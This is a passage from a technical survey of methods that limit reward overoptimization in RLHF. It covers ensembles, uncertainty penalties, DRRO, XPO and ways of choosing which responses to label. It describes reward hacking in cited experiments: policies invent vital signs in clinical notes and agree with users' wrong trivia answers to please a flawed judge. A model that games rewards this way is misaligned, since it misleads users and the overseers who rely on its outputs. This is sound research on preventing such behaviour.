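$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mu}{\beta} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)$$

Halving β doubles the weight on the mean reward but quadruples the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. One has a certain reward, and the other's reward has a mean 1 point higher and a standard deviation of 1. The uncertain response is more likely at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 its effective reward is 4 points below the other's and the policy almost never produces it.

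A weaker KL penalty lets the same reward error change the odds much more, so a larger uncertainty penalty may be appropriate. But the formula gives a far larger penalty than developers have needed in practice. Coste and colleagues used a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty estimates, so part of this gap could come from the ensembles' poor calibration rather than from the theory.

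They also write that the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide", and that they tie them together for simplicity. A developer can separate them by using one coefficient in the effective reward and another in the KL penalty, as Zhai and colleagues do with β₁ and β₂. Splitting the KL penalty as well would give the developer three controls: α for entropy, β for likelihood under the reference, and λ for uncertainty about the reward.

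Even when the policy is kept close to the reference, separate caution about the reward can still be necessary. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on fixed data and then against a reward model. A more conservative first stage, meant to keep the policy close to the reference, could amplify reward hacking in the second stage, when the policy produced responses outside the reward model's data.

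### When all the reward models are wrong together

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. If every model in an ensemble, however large, gives 3 to a long, empty answer that is really worth −1, the mean and the lowest score are both 3, the variance is zero, and the effective reward is 3 at every β.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of this sharing comes from pretraining, the initial training on general text. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on each task's preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, models of the same size were about equally accurate. For example, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

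The reward models agreed less once a policy was optimized against one of them. When one reward model was used to select the best of n responses, models from the same pretraining run scored the selected responses higher than models from other runs did, at every size. Two models from different runs gave their top scores to different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Agreement fell further during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

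An ensemble whose members share a pretrained network will therefore miss many of the errors those members have in common. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. Adding a KL penalty improved results further. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest reward any member assigns, generally did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation.

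Even the most varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models made similar mistakes about these features, and policy training amplified those mistakes. Different pretraining seeds can't remove a bias in the human comparisons, because every ensemble member learns from the same labels.

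This helps explain why Coste and colleagues' results were more encouraging. Their ensemble members shared a pretrained network, but their labels came from a gold model with randomly flipped choices. Random flips don't favour any kind of response, whereas people may consistently favour long or confident ones. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for dialogue and summaries, so their test is closer to real RLHF.

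The objection applies even more strongly to the methods that need less compute. LoRA members share a frozen network, multiple output layers share nearly all of the network, and the last-layer estimate ignores possible errors in the embeddings. Ahmed and colleagues found that three output layers match three full models, perhaps partly because ordinary ensembles were not very diverse.

### Guarding against regret

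Distributionally robust optimization replaces the estimate for each response with a set of plausible rewards and trains the policy for the worst of them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the usual version of this is too pessimistic. Suppose the proxy rewards for one prompt may be wrong by a total of δ. An adversary who wants to lower the policy's reward will subtract δ from its most common response, so the usual method maximizes

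$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \delta\,\max_i \pi_i$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward and π_i is the probability of response i. The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, and with a large δ the best policy treats good and bad responses alike.

The proposed method, DRRO, minimizes regret, meaning the gap between the policy and the best policy under the same altered rewards. To create the most regret, the adversary adds δ to a response that scores well but that the policy rarely produces. The worst-case regret is

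$$\delta + \max_i(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$$

For three responses with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the two methods give these probabilities:

| δ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret (DRRO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 48%, 43%, 8% |

DRRO still spreads probability as δ grows, but it favours responses with higher scores. In training, it adds a bonus to the GRPO reward, and this bonus is largest for sampled responses with a high proxy score and a low current probability. The bonus encourages variety among high-scoring responses without an entropy term or a KL penalty.

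The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on dialogue prompts, with five seeds per method and a larger reward model as the gold standard. The table shows each method's highest gain in gold reward over the starting policy during training.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
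| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, contrary to Coste and colleagues' results. BSPO, the support-based method that had beaten PPO in Dai and colleagues' tests, also did worse. Comparing peak scores favours methods that climb high before they decline, because it assumes that the developer can stop training at the right moment. Coste and colleagues mostly compared scores at the end of training, where resistance to overoptimization matters more. A developer using DRRO would still need to stop in time, since every method could deteriorate once the policy had drifted far enough.

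The theory behind DRRO also doesn't cover the most worrying errors. DRRO provably achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case method if the proxy ranks all responses correctly and is wrong only about the size of the differences. Response F violates that assumption because it has the highest proxy score and the lowest true reward, and DRRO would give it the largest share of the output.

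A KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the reward itself, so the paper proposes correcting the reward first and then deciding how far the policy may move.

DRRO's correction still relies on KL divergence, because the best-performing version increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference. To justify this, the paper takes the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' limit on the gain from a given KL budget and applies it to the size of the reward model's error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the inequality gives no limit, so the KL divergence can't be used to decide how large δ should be.

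## Collecting labels where the policy is heading

Penalizing uncertainty makes sense when the comparisons are fixed. A developer who can pay for more labels can instead raise the scores of uncertain responses during training, so that the policy produces them and labelers judge them.

### When uncertainty should raise a score

Suppose a prompt has a familiar answer, K, and an unfamiliar one, L, and the reward model estimates both at 1.0. K's reward is certain. L is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, so its reward has a standard deviation of 2. A simple rule scores each response at its mean plus c times its standard deviation:

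| | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism (c = −0.5) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| No adjustment (c = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Optimism (c = +0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With fixed data, K and L have the same expected reward, so the case for pessimism depends on selection. A policy that searches thousands of responses for the highest scores tends to find those the reward model overrates, and most of these have uncertain scores.

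Suppose the developer can collect one comparison between K and L. By the Bradley–Terry formula, L wins 88% of the time if it is worth 3 and 12% of the time if it is worth −1. If L wins, its expected reward rises to 2.5 and the developer uses it. If it loses, the developer uses K. The average reward is then 1.76, compared with 1.0 without the label. The whole gain comes from uncertainty about L's reward, since a label on a response known to be worth 1 would not raise the average.

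### Exploratory preference optimization

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds optimism to online DPO. In each round of online DPO, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a labeler picks the better one, and DPO refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because the policy produces new kinds of responses only by chance.

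Random sampling may not find the best answers for people to label. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in a million times, and this answer is worth 1 point more than any other. With β = 0.05 and a correct reward, the optimal policy would write it 99.8% of the time. But if the policy keeps producing it at the reference's rate, 100,000 comparisons have only an 18% chance of including it. The KL penalty is weak enough to allow the answer, but labelers will probably never see it.

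Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen even with two possible responses. When β is below about 0.087, then for some reference policy, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 of a point below the optimum for ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

Their method, XPO, draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference. It then minimizes

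$$\text{DPO loss} + \kappa \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)$$

where κ sets the strength of the optimism. The added term lowers the probability of the reference's responses, so that probability has to go elsewhere. The DPO loss still penalizes moving it to responses that have lost comparisons, which leaves the ones that nobody has judged.

In Rafailov and colleagues' three-response example, DPO's loss is the same whether the policy splits its output between the two judged responses or favours the third, unjudged one. XPO's extra term makes the loss lower for the policy that favours the third response, because that policy gives a judged response a log-probability of −6.9 instead of −0.7. In the next round, the policy generates the third response and a labeler compares it with one from the reference policy.

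This counts as optimism because of how DPO represents rewards. At the optimum, for any response ỹ,

$$V(x) = r(x,\tilde y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y|x)}$$

where V(x) is the highest penalized reward that any policy could achieve on the prompt. If r(x, ỹ) stays the same, a lower π(ỹ|x) implies a higher V(x). The policy therefore acts as if the best reward function consistent with the data were true. If that guess is right, the reward is high, and if it is wrong, the label corrects it.

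Drawing ỹ from the reference also keeps the comparisons informative. If both responses were sampled from the policy after it had moved 99.8% of its probability to the third response, nearly every pair would contain that response twice.

With this change, the number of labels needed to come within ε of the optimum grows like C/ε², where C, the coverability coefficient, measures how well the best single distribution could cover every policy under consideration. When there are two responses, C is at most 2, even if the reference policy almost never produces one of them. An entropy bonus has no comparable effect, because it rewards spreading probability over familiar and unfamiliar responses alike.

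The guarantee requires that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that density ratios stay within a limit. Training would also have to find the exact minimum of a non-convex objective, which probably becomes harder as β shrinks. Like the guarantee for χPO, this one includes a factor of e^{2R}, where R is the range of the reward. In a small experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration while using considerably less preference data. Xie and colleagues call the work an initial step towards a theory of exploration in RLHF.

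### The same term with the opposite sign

Huang and colleagues, who developed χPO for fixed data, observe that XPO negates a term that other researchers add to DPO for pessimism. That term is a supervised loss, which raises the probability of the reference's responses. In the three-response example, it would favour giving the judged responses 50% each.

The optimistic version's guarantee holds for general sets of policies, whereas the pessimistic version's guarantee needs a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. Huang and colleagues call this rather surprising. Optimism also has a practical advantage, because overrating a response leads to collecting the label that corrects the mistake, while underrating one keeps it out of the data.

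Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both signs in one formula. They choose the reward function that minimizes

$$\ell(r) - s\,\kappa\,V^*(r)$$

where ℓ(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons and V*(r) is the highest penalized reward that a policy could reach if r were correct. They set s to +1 when they can collect labels and to −1 when they can't.

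Suppose no comparison includes L, so rewards of 3 and −1 for L fit the data equally well. If the reference writes L once in 1,000 times and β = 0.1, V* is about 2.3 when L's reward is 3 and 1.0 when it is −1. With s = +1, training uses the reward of 3 and the policy writes L almost every time, while with s = −1, training uses −1 and the policy writes K.

Cen and colleagues show that the extra term amounts to a forward KL divergence from a fixed calibration policy, which sets the zero point of the rewards. Training moves the policy towards the calibration policy when the data is fixed, and away from it when new labels are collected. A developer therefore has to choose the term's sign as well as its size, and the right sign depends on whether anyone will label the policy's new outputs.

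### Two exploration strategies and their rates

Wu and colleagues extend optimism from the KL penalty to other f-divergences. In each round of their first algorithm, the current policy generates one response and the previous round's policy generates the other. The algorithm fits a reward function to all the labels and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It measures uncertainty about a pair of responses by looking for two candidate reward functions that differ greatly on that pair but little on past pairs. With a linear reward, this is essentially the last-layer estimate that AdvPO subtracts from a policy's advantage, except that this algorithm adds it.

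Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret, the total shortfall of the policies it uses, grows only like log T over T rounds. This is because the penalized objective is nearly flat around its optimum, so the shortfall depends on the square of the reward error. If the error shrinks like 1/√t, the shortfall shrinks like 1/t. With a shortfall of exactly 1/t in round t, the total would be 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million. But the bound is proportional to 1/β, so it loosens as the penalty weakens.

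Calculating the bonus takes a lot of computation, so their other algorithm avoids it. It samples responses for labelling according to how much a small change in reward would change their probability. Under a KL penalty, this is the same as sampling from the current policy. Under KL plus chi-squared, the algorithm multiplies the reference probability of a response with density ratio z by z/(1 + 2z). A ratio of 100 then gives 1.5 times the weight of a ratio of 1, compared with 100 times under KL. The algorithm sometimes pairs a response sampled towards high scores with one sampled towards low scores, which helps it find both overrated and underrated responses.

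Wu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of this algorithm's final policy shrinks like 1/T, but only in the limit of many rounds. Both results assume Bradley–Terry labels, a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Neither result covers a pure chi-squared penalty.

In their simulations, the sensitivity-based algorithm did better than the optimistic one. Greedy sampling, which follows the estimated reward with no bonus, was also competitive. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the penalized policy, which explores somewhat on its own. That is plausible with only 10 possible responses, but the simulations don't test the case that worried Xie and colleagues, in which the best response is too rare to sample by chance.

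### Getting more out of old labels

The argument for *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reweights old comparisons instead of buying new ones, begins with a reward model that is too simple to match people's judgements everywhere. Ordinary training finds the best fit on the supervised model's responses, π₁, and even unlimited data of that kind wouldn't make it the best fit on the current policy's responses. The method, OCRM, therefore multiplies the loss on each old comparison by

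$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\,\pi_1(y_l|x)}$$

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. If the current policy is three times as likely as the supervised model to write each response, the comparison counts nine times as much.

OCRM alternates between refitting the reward model and running PPO for 100,000 samples. At each new stage, it also moves the KL reference to the current policy, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate there. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 63% of the time with PPO and 74% with three stages of OCRM, averaged over three seeds. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 65% to 80%. The gains on a chatbot dataset were only about three points.

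An ablation with the smaller Pythia model separates the changes, though with one seed each:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference produced 7.9 of the 9 points gained by two-stage OCRM. The remaining point is smaller than the variation between seeds, which was two to three points in the main experiment. Three stages did better, but one seed is weak evidence that the reweighting was responsible.

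The weights give another reason for doubt. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate, so the experiments use weights raised to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, which leaves the comparisons almost equally weighted. A power of 0.03, which would turn a million into 1.5, gave a slightly lower win rate. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from the moving reference. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped PPO, but less than OCRM did.

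### Choosing which responses to label

When a developer can afford only a few expert labels, the choice of which responses to label matters a great deal. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who optimizes against a cheap judge, such as a language model with a scoring rubric. Before the final training run, experts label n responses, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge. Labelling ordinary responses from the starting model won't reveal the judge's errors on responses that this model rarely writes, even though optimization will push the model toward them.

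Their main inequality bounds the policy's shortfall by

$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \times \text{coverage factor} \times \text{remaining variance of the judge's error}$$

where the variance is measured on the distribution that supplies the labelled responses. The coverage factor is the largest density ratio between any policy that training might produce and that distribution. A chi-squared penalty keeps density ratios small by restricting the policy. Here the developer leaves the policy free and changes the distribution in the denominator.

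Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so Dandapanthula and colleagues minimize the worst case. They take the highest probability that any plausible policy gives each response, then rescale these numbers to add up to one. The result is the envelope distribution. In this example, training could produce either of two policies:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Equal mixture | Envelope |
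|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 47% |
| Response 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Response 3 | 0% | 70% | 35% | 41% |
| Largest density ratio | | | 2.0 | 1.7 |

No distribution can keep every ratio below 1.7. To keep every ratio at or below C, a distribution must give each response a probability of at least its highest value divided by C. The highest values are 80%, 20% and 70%, which add up to 1.7. Since the distribution's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, C must be at least 1.7. The coverability coefficient in XPO's guarantee is the same minimum, taken over all the policies the network could represent.

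To apply this to language models, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the original judge. They acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. Under this assumption, the envelope has a simple form that the developer can sample from by training a policy against the uncorrected judge, drawing responses from it, and rejecting some of the more common ones. The labels are therefore collected on the kinds of responses that optimization is moving toward, with extra weight on those the policy still rarely produces.

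They tested the method on clinical notes written from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs, so a policy could raise its score by inventing them. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, and a 4-billion-parameter policy then trained on the corrected judge's preferences.

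Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After 128 updates, that share rose to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the starting model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the starting model's notes and rose only slightly, to 0.658, with the envelope's.

A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Using 256 labels on the starting model's answers lowered the error rate only to 33.5%, while using 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope lowered it to 2.1%. Labelling every right and wrong answer took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model. This ratio is close to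 1/0.031, as the theory predicts when wrong answers make up 3.1% of the starting model's output. The researchers computed the optimal policy exactly from two possible answers per question, so the experiment tests the choice of labels without the complications of training.

### Retraining on the optimized policy's responses

Dandapanthula and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as the usual defence against reward hacking. Developers train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. This finds errors that optimization has already exploited, without needing a formula to predict them. Moving the KL reference is easier to justify here than in OCRM, because the new labels cover the region around the current policy.

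They also tested a single step of this loop by labelling responses from the policy trained against the uncorrected judge. The table shows the results for clinical notes after 64 updates, with eight labels per run and three seeds:

| Source of the labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.7 |
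| Judge-optimized policy | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.6 |

Labelling notes from the optimized policy raised quality by 0.09 over labelling notes from the starting model, and was at least as good as using the envelope. The optimized-policy and envelope methods chose 17 of the same 24 notes, so the envelope's reweighting made little difference.

The reweighting matters more when a judge overrates several kinds of response by different amounts. In a simulation where the judge overrated four bad responses by between 1.5 and 8 points, the optimized policy converged on the most overrated one. Labels on the policy's output corrected only that error, while 64 labels from the envelope removed nearly all the shortfall. Repeating the loop might reveal the remaining errors one at a time, but each round would require another training run and batch of labels. Dandapanthula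 and colleagues tested only one round, so their results don't show how quickly the gains shrink over several.

### Costs, mistaken labelers and deployment

The number of labels needed depends on how well each correction generalizes. Eight notes were enough to fix the clinical rubric because the model that rewrote it turned a few examples into general rules about invented findings. In the trivia experiment, each label corrected one answer to one question, so 58 questions needed hundreds of labels. Huang and colleagues note that new feedback reduces overoptimization but is costly and often impractical to gather.

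More labels also don't help if people misjudge the responses. Xie and colleagues hope that exploration could take models beyond human ability, because recognizing a good new idea is usually easier than producing one. That is reasonable for a proof that someone can check line by line, but less certain for a persuasive argument in a field the labeler doesn't know. If labelers prefer a confident wrong answer, an optimistic policy will try it and collect favourable labels. Exploration then finds the responses that people overrate most, and their labels shrink the uncertainty estimate. The trivia experiment avoided this problem by using answers that the researchers had checked against outside sources. Labelers who shared the user's false belief would have confirmed the judge's error.

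Trying an uncertain response is also different from deploying it. If L turns out to be worth −1, a policy that writes it for a labeler has used one label, while a policy that gives it to every user has given them all a bad answer. Of the two guarantees from Wu and colleagues, the one on regret covers every policy used during learning, so it suits a system that learns from live users. The one on final shortfall covers only the last policy, so it suits exploration in private. For an agent that can delete files or send messages, even one trial may do harm, so the developer needs an isolated environment or a person to review each action before it runs.

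A developer can train one policy to write responses for labelers, with uncertainty added to its reward, and another to answer users, with uncertainty subtracted. When a labeler judges L favourably, the policy that answers users can start writing it too.
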